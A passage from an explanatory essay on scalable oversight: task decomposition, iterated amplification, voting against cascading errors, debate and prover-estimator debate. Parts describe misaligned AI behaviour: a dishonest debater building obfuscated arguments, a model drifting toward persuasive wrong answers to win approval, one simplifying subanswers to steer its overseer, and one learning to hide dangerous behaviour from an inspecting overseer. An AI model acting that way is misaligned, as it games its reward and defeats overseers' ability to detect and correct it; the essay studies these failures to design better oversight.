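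Wolfson and colleagues tested whether the workers' decompositions were useful in a system that answers questions from Wikipedia. Searching with the decomposed steps found both of the paragraphs needed for 59.2% of questions, compared with 46.3% when searching with the original question. Answering the steps one at a time raised the answer score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, only from 43.3 to 44.6 out of 100. Giving the paragraphs found with the steps to a model that read the original question raised it to 52.4. So the decompositions helped mostly by finding the right text. However, the step-by-step system lacked some operators, including the one for yes/no questions, so this is weak evidence that answering in steps is a poor method.

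### Choosing subgoals when planning is costly

The BREAK data show which decompositions people write down but don't explain why they choose them. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people split a task to make planning cheaper without doing the task much worse. They study the task of finding a short route through a network of places. If a person at place s plans a route to a subgoal z, the result is a route π with |π| steps, and planning takes time t. The final goal is g, and Z is the set of subgoals the person can use. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

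```
R(s, z)   = average over π and t of (−|π| − t)
V(s, g)   = max over z in Z ∪ {g} of [R(s, z) + V(z, g)],  with V(g, g) = 0
Value(Z)  = average of V(s, g) over the trips a person may have to make
```

The first line penalizes walking and thinking at the same rate. The second picks the best chain of subgoals for one trip, which may be empty. The third scores a set of subgoals by how well it works across all the trips, and the best decomposition is the set with the highest score.

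One of their examples is a person who walks from work to the post office by way of a familiar café. Suppose planning a route of d steps means considering about 3ᵈ possibilities, and each step walked or possibility considered subtracts one from the score. If the post office is six steps away, planning the whole route means considering 729 possibilities, so the score is −735. If the café is four steps from work and three from the post office, the two parts score −(4 + 81) and −(3 + 27), or −115 in total. Going through the café scores much better even though the walk is one step longer.

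Subgoals reduce the computation needed for planning if a person searches systematically, but not if they wander at random, because they would then have to stumble on the subgoal before reaching the goal. Similarly, the best way to split a question in iterated amplification should depend on what X, the model being trained, can do easily, so it may change from one round of training to the next.

To test the model, Correa and colleagues had each participant learn one of 30 randomly chosen networks of eight places. Participants made 60 trips, seeing only the connections from their current place. Then, for each of ten further trips, they named a place they would visit along the way and the place, if any, they would set as a subgoal. Correa and colleagues analysed the 806 people who had learned to find efficient routes.

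Among the models that derive subgoals from a principle, Correa and colleagues' model, assuming a search that looks one step further each time it fails, predicted participants' answers best. The two rival theories were that people infer how the network divides into regions and that they look for the most compact description of good routes. A simple rule based on *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, predicted the answers even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like this rule as a shortcut to their model's answer, since the two make very similar predictions.

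The reported statistics for the question about subgoals imply that the model gave the place a person chose a probability of about 20% on average (a geometric average), compared with 14% for a random guess among the seven options. Betweenness reached a similar figure. Both are clearly better than chance, but an H′ that knew only these rules would often choose a different subgoal from the person it was imitating. The link to behaviour is also modest. When people had earlier taken one of several equally short routes, the route went through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. People named these subgoals minutes after the trips, which may have weakened the link.

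The model also doesn't explain how people find good subgoals. Finding the best set by brute force takes more computation than solving the task, and even betweenness requires knowing the shortest routes between all pairs of places. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) offer a possible answer. They trained small neural networks to predict shortest routes in the same 30 networks of places and in larger ones. When several routes were equally short, the trained networks preferred those through places with high betweenness, although the training data did not favour them. The effect was small but consistent, and it did not appear when the training data consisted of random walks. People might therefore pick up the preference by practising efficient routes. However, a version that could fill in the places along a route in any order did not start with the places people name as subgoals,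 so the learned preference is not the same as deliberate decomposition.

*The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (Wientjes and Holroyd, 2024) suggests that people may split tasks by learning to predict which events tend to follow one another, with less weight on distant ones. Events that often occur together then form subtasks, without the learner weighing planning costs. This idea fits an earlier study, described in *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, in which people choosing between two equally long paths through a maze preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of places.

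Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, trace people's hierarchical strategies to limits on what they can do at once. They trained neural networks with a bottleneck in parallel processing, a limited capacity for considering alternatives, and noisy memory. Only networks with all three limits behaved like people. The result supports the idea that people decompose tasks to save scarce resources, but it also implicates memory, which the cost formula leaves out. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people problems that required planning between one and eight subgoals ahead, and found that they tended to plan only as far ahead as each problem required.

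### Which part of the work each experiment tests

The experiments differ in what they left to people and what the experimenters supplied:

| Experiment | Splitting | Combining | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim trees | Experts who knew the answer | Judges for one step, then a fixed rule | Judges |
| Relay | Participants, if they chose to | Participants | Known answers to the puzzles |
| Mosaic sessions | Participants | Participants | Known answers to the SAT questions |
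| BREAK | Crowd workers | Fixed operators | Expert reviewers |
| Subgoals in a network | Participants | Joining routes end to end | Comparison with models |

The best evidence of human skill comes from BREAK and the network study, and it concerns splitting questions or tasks. In both, combining the parts takes no judgement. A place in a network is also an unusually self-contained subgoal, because someone planning the second half of the trip needs to know only where it starts, whereas someone judging one step in an argument about a film may need the whole review.

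These experiments isolate combining, the step where people's values mostly entered in the transit example, less than any other step. Participants did the combining in Relay and Mosaic, but when a group failed, any step could have been the cause. The "oracles" that Ought introduced to save time in Mosaic could help separate the causes. Oracles were participants with full background information and no time limit who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. If oracles answered all of a person's subquestions and the person still got the main question wrong, the fault would have to lie in the splitting or the combining. An experimenter who also supplied a split known to work could then measure the combining by itself.

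## How errors spread through a question tree

One helper's mistake can travel up a question tree and spoil the final answer. In Ought's claim trees, a single weak step was enough to reject a claim, and the multiplication 351 × 5019 is just as fragile. Suppose that a tree has n steps, that all of them must be right, and that each goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The final answer is then right with probability

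(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this is about 37%. With 1,000 steps it is 0.004%.

The usual remedy is to put each question to three copies and take the answer that at least two of them give. This fails only if two or more copies are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.03% when e is 1%. A hundred such steps are all correct about 97% of the time, but they take three times the work.

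The votes have to take place at every step. If three copies each work through all 100 steps and compare only their final answers, at least two of them finish without a mistake only 30% of the time, compared with 37% for a single copy.

### Mistakes that copies share

The 97% figure depends on the copies making mistakes independently, but copies of one policy tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where H is deterministic, as Patchwork assumes, three copies who see the same workspace always give the same answer.

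Between these extremes, suppose that some of a copy's mistakes come from questions that every copy gets wrong, while the rest are random. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the chance that every step is right is:

| Share of mistakes that all copies make together | Three votes per step | Unlimited votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

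If half the mistakes are shared, even unlimited voting cannot raise accuracy above 61%. Voting makes errors more likely on questions that copies usually get wrong. For example, if each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 65% of the time.

Some evidence on shared mistakes comes from reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an AI's output. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models were more robust than single ones, especially when the members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training). But an AI could still exploit a group whose members had similar error patterns. Copies of X differ even less, since they share all their training and vary only in the random choices they make while answering.

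### Reliability amplification

Repeated amplification makes the problem worse. Suppose H consults ten copies of X, one bad answer spoils the result, and distillation reproduces the resulting failure rate exactly. A failure rate of one in a million then grows to about 10% after five rounds and 63% after six. Ought concludes that any such scheme must amplify reliability along with capability.

In 2016, Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, which is meant to turn a policy into one of similar ability with a much smaller chance of failure. The original policy behaves well on every input with probability 1 − ε and acts as an adversary with probability ε. Christiano's procedure draws three agents from the policy and lets them talk. Each agent proposes an action, then votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

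With ε = 1%, two or more of the three agents are bad only 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. If the two good agents can't tell which proposal is bad, the system in effect chooses at random and picks the bad one a third of the time. The total failure rate is then about 1%, the same as without the vote. If they always recognise the bad proposal, the rate falls to 0.03%. Any better-than-chance ability to recognise it lowers the rate somewhat, and the procedure can be repeated.

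Voting is harder on open-ended tasks than on a sum because good answers can differ. Three sensible people who draft a plan for a transit system will produce three different plans. Christiano imagines a policy that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree with each other, a vote can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Tasks with several steps add another difficulty. If a group of three adopts one agent's first move and that agent later fails, the other two may not know what the move was meant to lead to unless all three worked out a plan beforehand.

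The three agents also need to be about equally able, since a much cleverer adversary could win the discussion. Time they spend criticising each other's proposals is time they don't spend on the task, so making them more reliable reduces their capability somewhat. Christiano hoped that combining the two kinds of amplification would still increase capability without increasing the failure rate. For example, if one round of capability amplification adds 3 units of ability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while one round of reliability amplification removes 4 units and divides the rate by 100, then two rounds of the first and one of the second add 2 units and leave the failure rate unchanged. He considered a net gain like this plausible but far from certain. Without it, cascading failures could defeat the plan to build a strong agent out of weak ones.

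A commenter pointed out that the scheme seems to assume a small chance of failure on every input, and would backfire on inputs where most copies fail. Christiano confirmed that a good policy under this definition must behave well on all inputs. Inputs on which every copy fails, as in the last row of the table, fall under the separate problem of security amplification.

### Inconclusive replies and checks

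The form of the replies can also limit how far errors spread. One option is to make failure a value of its own:

```
Answer = Value | Inconclusive
```

The "?" in the 2018 experiments served this purpose, as does the "I don't know" at the start of Ought's persistent workspaces. Reporting failures can help a lot even if the copies know no more than before. Suppose that a copy fails on 1% of questions but notices nine out of ten of its failures and replies "inconclusive". If the asker puts those questions to another copy, it gets wrong answers to only about 0.1% of all its questions. A hundred steps then all succeed about 90% of the time instead of 37%, with about 1% more calls. This assumes that the second copy doesn't fail on the same question, and that H asks again instead of guessing.

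H can also check subanswers against each other. The digits of 351 add up to 9, so 351 is a multiple of 9, and the digits of any whole-number multiple of 351 must also add up to a multiple of 9. The digits of the correct product, 1,761,669, add up to 36, while those of the mistaken 1,761,679 add up to 37. But the check misses 1,716,669, in which two digits have changed places. When copies share mistakes, checks can catch errors that votes miss, because a copy that always gets the product wrong may still add its digits correctly. Checks work best where the subanswers constrain one another tightly, as in arithmetic, and can't expose a bad guess that two transit forecasts share.

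### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that voting at every step can keep a very long task free of errors under the right conditions. They used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, reasoning models that had to write out a whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

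Meyerson and colleagues split the task as far as possible, into one move per call to a language model. Each prompt contained the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model returned its move and the new position, which went into the next prompt.

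For each move, the system collected replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a reply is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong replies agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of getting through all the moves, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. With an error rate of 1%, a lead of four would give a 99% chance. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

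The formula also explains why the task is split so finely. If one call had to make 1,000 moves with an error rate of 1% per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would take a very long time to collect matching votes. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a required lead of three votes. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

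Different votes sometimes made mistakes on the same move. If mistakes were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but Meyerson and colleagues found far more such moves when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted replies and asking again reduced the number of moves that both votes got wrong. A discarded reply works much like an "inconclusive" one, except that a program detects the problem from the reply's length or format.

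One move still needed 18 votes. In the sample replies that got it wrong, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk of a pile, disk 14, for the top one, and put disk 13 on it. Two of these replies recorded the new pile differently, so they counted as different answers and split the wrong votes.

This is the easy case for decomposition. The prompt supplied the strategy, so no call had to work out how to divide the task. Each move has a single right answer, which makes votes easy to count, and the position of 20 disks always fits into a short message. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. In an early experiment on the harder problem of finding a decomposition, copies of the same small model proposed ways to split a multiplication, voted on the proposals, and voted again on the answers. The copies solved every problem with two five-digit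 numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Meyerson and colleagues regard it as an open question whether some important problems can't be split into such small steps, or can be split only in ways nobody could feasibly find.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Votes and checks at each step help only if someone who looks at the faulty step has a fair chance of noticing the fault. Beth Barnes and Christiano worked on debate at OpenAI, where people who knew physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. Barnes told AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan that a judge who has seen only one path through an argument can trust the rest if the second debater's search for a flaw ended at a step that holds up. This works only if the second debater can find a flaw when there is one.

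Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often fails. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument for it is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

Suppose N is the product of two huge secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that N isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime. To support this, the debater divides the numbers up to the square root of N into 1,024 ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims for each range that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these 1,024 claims is false.

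Suppose a judge could settle any one of these claims. Checking ten at random would find the false one about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take 973 checks. Random checks worked for the robust computations of Chen and colleagues, but this conclusion depends on every step. The debater can also make the false claim as rare as they like by splitting the ranges further.

Majority voting doesn't help either, because every copy of an honest agent considers each claim 99.9% likely to be true, so the majority accepts all 1,024. Someone who treats these small doubts as independent would conclude that N has a 37% chance of being prime, although the test has already shown that N is not prime.

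Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so the failure to find one proves little. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could construct an argument of this kind for every question they studied. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that supports the answer, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater either has a true claim to defend or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

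In formal logic, the recipe works exactly. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". One of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, which doubles the number of assertions each time but leaves only one false.

A correct argument may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains a mistake without being able to point to one. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument whose steps hold up when checked, and two debaters who disagree about how likely a hidden flaw is. The honest debater may have good reasons for confidence but no way to convey them, for instance if they come from solving hundreds of similar problems.

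Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it, because the argument is either short or robust. Limiting the debaters to polynomial time shrinks the class of problems that debate with cross-examination can solve from NEXP to MA. MA contains the problems whose written-out solutions a randomised program can check in polynomial time.

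Barnes explained in a comment that amplification has an equivalent problem. H may split a question into subquestions that X can't answer. If X gives plausible answers anyway, it isn't always possible to tell the tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it. This can happen without any dishonesty, because H can't tell in advance which subquestions X can't answer.

### Prover-estimator debate

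Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by having a debater write out the whole argument, however long it is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require the second debater to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, answers a yes/no question and splits it into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only states how likely the claims are to be true. A debate goes as follows:

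1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover declares this probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether it makes the original claim true. If the estimator's numbers don't fit together, the claim comes out true more or less often than the estimator first stated. The prover gains the difference, on average, if it named the right direction, and loses it otherwise.
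5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim and its probability.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The prover also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the example with the number N, the dishonest prover claims that N is prime, and the estimator gives this a probability of 0. The prover splits the argument into the first 512 ranges and the last 512. The estimator replies that exactly one half contains a factor and that each half is equally likely to contain it. N is composite in either case, which agrees with the first estimate, so the prover gains nothing. The prover continues with one half, whose claim has a probability of 50%, and could profit only by knowing whether the factor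 is there. When the prover splits that half, the estimator gives a 50% chance that neither quarter contains the factor and a 25% chance for each quarter, which is again consistent. The estimator can continue like this down to a single range without needing to know where the factor is.

A dishonest estimator could use the same numbers against a true claim whose steps are all necessary. It could give the claim a probability of 0 and spread its doubt so thinly over the steps that each estimate is almost right. The protocol therefore needs arguments to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

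Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of them do, an opponent must overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority. Picking that quarter at random gives each favourable study a 25% chance of being overturned and reverses the conclusion every time, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion requires q subclaims to all be true, an opponent can reverse it by overturning one of them at random, so ρ is q.

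The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from each round to the next, so that catching a false estimate late in the debate outweighs earlier losses. For a debate with d levels of splitting, the theorem has two parts:

- If the prover is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, it expects a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator.
- For every prover, there is an estimator with not much more computing power that limits the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

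A prover that lies on 40% of questions therefore gets at most about 60% of what it would get by always being honest. The second part doesn't require stable arguments, so a prover can't gain from an obfuscated one. Training has to approximate a game in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then adapts to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update. The main theorem in the paper's first version was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

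The protocol seems worth using when ρ is well below the number of subclaims per level. With ten subclaims per level and five levels, a full tree has 100,000 branches. If the arguments are stable with ρ = 4, a useful training signal takes on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, debates. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 10 and the advantage disappears. The estimator also needs enough computing power to give a probability for every combination of subclaims. The bound in the theorem grows with q × 2^(3q), which is over ten billion for ten subclaims.

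Nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the exceptions are mostly mathematical and that a program could check the proofs instead. The theorem also concerns average rewards, so a single debate doesn't show whether its answer is right.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the result in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. It was always possible to be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and Barnes's concern was how to accept the honest ones that look the same. Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, thought the result might matter more than that. The theorem supports Barnes on the main point, because an honest prover with only unstable arguments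 loses.

Another commenter asked what happens if people systematically misjudge certain claims, for example by rating everything that sounds negative as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so it could steer every debate towards such a claim. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem. If people's judgements are biased in this way, even a tree with every branch worked out could give the wrong answer, so the problem exists before the debate starts.

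## Training a model from the decomposition policy

In prover-estimator debate, a person gives a judgement only at the end of a long game. Iterated amplification uses much more of the person's work, because every subquestion H asks and every conclusion H draws can become training data. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues implemented this as a loop that trains the human predictor H′ and the agent X at the same time.

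### Four processes in parallel

The loop runs four processes side by side:

1. A program draws a question from a distribution 𝒟 of training questions. H answers it with help from X, and the program records the transcript, which contains the question, each subquestion with X's answer, and H's final answer.
2. H′ learns to predict what H did at each step of these transcripts.
3. The program draws more questions and has H′ answer them with help from X. It keeps only each question and its final answer.
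4. X learns to predict the final answer from the question.

Christiano and colleagues describe the learning targets in prose. In the notation used so far, they come to:

```
Transcript = Question × List(Question × Answer) × Answer

H′ : Workspace → Δ(Action)            loss(H′) = average of −log H′(a | w)
X  : Context × Question → Δ(Answer)   loss(X)  = average of −log X(A | C, Q)
```

Here w is the workspace H saw at some step, a is the action H took, A is an answer from the third process, and C is the data the question Q is about, such as the list of connections in a network. Each loss is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to the recorded output and grows as that probability falls.

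X reads all of C, but H and H′ see only small parts of it. They do this by asking *primitive questions*, which the program answers correctly from the data without using X. These lookups bring correct information from the data into the training answers.

### Thirteen steps of a permutation

One of the five tasks, applying a permutation σ to an item up to 63 times, shows how the loop works. A permutation never sends two items to the same one. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1, and the question is where 1 ends up after thirteen applications, written σ¹³(1).

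H halves the number of applications and, if it is odd, looks up one more at the end. The transcript for σ¹³(1) gives H′ four examples to learn from:

| What H saw | What H did |
|---|---|
| Only the question, σ¹³(1) | Ask: σ⁶(1)? |
| Also σ⁶(1) = 4 | Ask: σ⁶(4)? |
| Also σ⁶(4) = 2 | Ask: σ(2)?, a primitive question |
| Also σ(2) = 7 | Reply: 7 |

X, by contrast, learns from a single example, with the question σ¹³(1) and the answer 7. The example includes none of the intermediate steps, so X has to produce the answer directly.

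At the start, X's answers are random, but H can work out σ²(x) and σ³(x) from lookups alone, and X learns to copy these answers. The amplified system can then answer questions about four to seven applications of σ, because X can now answer each half. X learns those answers too, and the next rounds add 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63 applications. In the 2018 experiments, X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X had been on questions half as long, because it needed several correct answers from X at once.

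H′ has to keep learning because X keeps changing. Early on, X might output 3 for σ⁶(1), and H would then ask about σ⁶(3). On this task H treats wrong answers exactly like right ones, but a person's reactions to nonsense are a poor guide to what they would do with sensible answers. New transcripts are also the only way to correct H′, and any systematic error in H′ affects every answer X learns from until it is corrected.

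A loop in which X learns from its own answers could easily become unstable. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues had the amplified system consult an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one. This seemed to help in early experiments.

### What the 2018 experiments found

The other four tasks have the same form. Each has a large body of data, a family of questions about it, and a short program that serves as H:

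| Task | How H splits a question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a permutation many times | Does half the applications, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Finding the value of a variable defined by other variables | Looks up the definition and asks for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Finding the label that all items in a connected group share | Asks for an item on the way to the labelled one, then for that item's label | 20,000 |
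| Finding the distance between two places in a network | Asks for the first stop, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Adding up a function over all strings that match a pattern | Fills in the first star with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with supervised learning, in which X learned from the correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower, even though X got correct answers only through H's lookups and combinations. Both methods started with problems of eight items and added one item whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly, up to 64 items.

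Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while the loop needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. At one minute each, 24,000 calls would take a person 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and ten million labels would take more than 80 working years.

The loop saves human effort but not computation. X still has to train on a huge number of questions, and the system has to produce the answers itself, using three to ten calls to X and H′ per question. X trains on each answer about ten times before the program discards it, so producing an answer takes roughly as much computation as learning from it. Altogether, the loop needs about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. Having X process the data once and then answer many questions about them, including H's subquestions, made training about ten times faster.

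### What a program in place of H leaves untested

These tasks are learnable because the hand-coded H already contains a good decomposition. Suppose H instead found σᵏ(x) by asking for σᵏ⁻¹(x) and then looking up where σ sends the result. Every answer would still follow correctly from its subanswers, but after learning σ³(x), X would need 60 more rounds to learn σ⁶³(x), whereas halving k at each step takes four. Someone worked out the halving method before training began, so the experiments don't show whether a person would find a good decomposition for an unfamiliar question.

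They also do not show that a model can learn decompositions from people, whose choices are less regular than a program's. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and thought that H′ might have to be a high-quality language model. They chose tasks with known answers because the experiments needed few resources and the results were easy to check. They designed the method for tasks whose answers nobody knows, where there would be no accuracy curve to show whether X had settled on a wrong but consistent set of answers.

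The experiments show that X can learn from a target that depends on X itself without the process breaking down, which was uncertain in 2018. The remaining doubts are therefore mostly about H.

### Training on every subquestion

X can help H only with questions like those it has trained on, so the training distribution 𝒟 must cover every subquestion that H asks, every subquestion of those, and so on. That is, the set of training questions must be *closed* under decomposition. If X trained only on comparisons of transit designs, it would not learn to estimate what a tunnel costs. H would then get poor answers about tunnels, which would lead to poor answers about the designs.

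The frequency of each question also matters, because more of X's capacity goes to common questions. Christiano and colleagues gave a fifth of the questions to each of five ranges for the number of applications of σ (2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63). If the number were drawn evenly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would involve at least 32 applications and only about 3% would involve two or three, although all the others depend on those.

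For realistic tasks, they leave it to the designer to turn the questions people care about into a suitable 𝒟. The mixture Christiano used to measure question complexity suggests one approach. Half of the time, the program picks a question that somebody cares about. Otherwise, it draws a question from 𝒟, has the system start answering it, and picks one of the subquestions that come up. This mixture covers every question H asks, but each level gets half the share of the level above. Questions five levels down would make up only 1 in 64 training questions, even though there are far more of them and the answers at higher levels depend on them.

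The subquestions also change during training. As X improves, H can ask about bigger pieces of a task, and a strange answer may lead H to ask something no designer expected. A fixed list of training questions would soon be out of date.

### Why the tree disappears

Each round of training uses only one level of decomposition, in which H′ splits a question and X answers the parts directly. The depth builds up across rounds, because X learned to answer those parts in earlier rounds, which relied on its answers from still earlier ones. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large tree of copies of H while answering in one step.

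Christiano and colleagues think it is important to discard the tree. People can often divide a task into easier parts, but solving the parts separately may be much less efficient than considering the task as a whole. X only has to match the answers, so it can find shortcuts. In the permutation example, it might learn to recognise that 1 is in a cycle of five items, so applying the permutation to 1 thirteen times gives the same result as applying it three times.

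The disadvantage is that the decomposition doesn't show how X reasons. Even if every step in the tree was sensible, X may reach the same answers in a way that goes wrong on new questions. Hubinger suggests having the amplified system inspect X for deceptive or dangerous behaviour whenever the training target changes. This overseer is at least as capable as every system X has learned to imitate. But X could still become more capable than the overseer by finding a much more compact way to do the same work, which is what makes distillation worthwhile. Alternatively, Hubinger suggests adding the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to X's loss, which discourages bad behaviour before it develops but may also teach X to hide it.

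### Imitation, approval and reward models

In the loop above, X learns to imitate the amplified system. The same H can also produce other training signals, and these differ in what the person has to deliver. In simplified notation, where X̄ is a copy of X that doesn't change during the update:

```
Imitation:
  loss(X)  = average of −log X(A | Q),  where A is Amp(X̄)'s answer to Q

Approval:
  loss(X)  = −average of s(Q, A),       where A is X's answer to Q and

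s is the score Amp(X̄) gives it

Recursive reward modelling:
  loss(r)  = average of (r(o) − s(o))², where s is the score that H,

helped by Aₖ₋₁, gives outcome o
  loss(Aₖ) = −average of r(o) over the outcomes that Aₖ brings about
```

With *imitation*, H has to produce the answer itself. The copy X̄ must stay fixed during the update because X could otherwise reduce its loss by influencing H. Hubinger notes that a model that accounted for its effect on H might give simpler and less useful subanswers to make H easier to predict.

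With *approval*, X proposes an answer and H only has to say how good it is, with help from copies of X. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* bases its optimism about this on the pairing, since a person alone may be unable to judge a system much smarter than they are. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, spells out the update. X samples an answer, the amplified system scores it, and X's parameters move in the direction

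s(Q, A) × ∇ log X(A | Q),

which makes an answer more likely in proportion to its score. This is REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Christiano commented that he usually has reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step.

Imitation and approval can lead to different results even with the same H. Suppose an honest answer would score 0.90 and a wrong but persuasive one 0.95, and H would almost never come up with the persuasive answer. A model that imitates H would almost never give it either. A model that maximises approval will move towards the persuasive answer if it ever samples it, and with enough training will give it every time. Wei Dai raised this worry in the comments on William_S's post. William_S agreed but argued that imitation has the same problem if H is free to search. H could have the system generate many answers, score each of them and return the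 best, and a model imitating H would then also learn to maximise the score. Rohin Shah objected that this is a form of reinforcement learning and no longer imitation learning.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects H's instructions. If H must not search for the highest-scoring answer, the instructions have to say so, and William_S thinks it might be hard to do this without making the system less capable. He hopes the scores can be made harder to exploit, either by having the amplified system spend more computation on each new answer it checks or by having it reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He doesn't present either idea as worked out.

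If H first writes an answer and then scores X's answer by how close it is to H's own, approval becomes equivalent to imitation. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses this to show that approval and recursive reward modelling can solve every problem in PSPACE, by the same strategy as weak HCH with the tape in the question. However, the practical reason for using approval is that judging an answer should take less work than producing one, and this advantage is lost in the proof because H has to produce an answer anyway.

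### Helping the person evaluate

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, proposes training a model r to predict a person's judgements and an agent to maximise the rewards that r gives. The agent may take many actions before anybody judges the result. *Recursive reward modelling* repeats this process on harder tasks. The person judges the first agent, A₁, without help, then judges each later agent, Aₖ, with help from Aₖ₋₁. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, the helper might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train an agent for it in the same way.

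The helpers' tasks therefore differ from the main agent's. Their subquestions help H evaluate a result, whereas in imitation they help H answer a question, and this changes what makes a decomposition good. Leike and colleagues point out that the person must check every aspect of the result, because the agent may push any unchecked aspect in an arbitrary direction. Someone who forgets to ask about flooding when comparing two transit designs gives an answer that ignores flooding. But if they forget it when judging an agent that designs transit systems, the agent may put the tunnels wherever digging is cheapest, including under a flood plain. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split up the evaluation and another look for anything the first has missed.

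The approach assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that this fails when there are few possible results, as with yes/no questions. The choice between two transit designs is an example, since anyone who can tell whether "the first one" is the right answer can also choose. Leike and colleagues argue that evaluating becomes easier than producing again if the person also asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check than to find.

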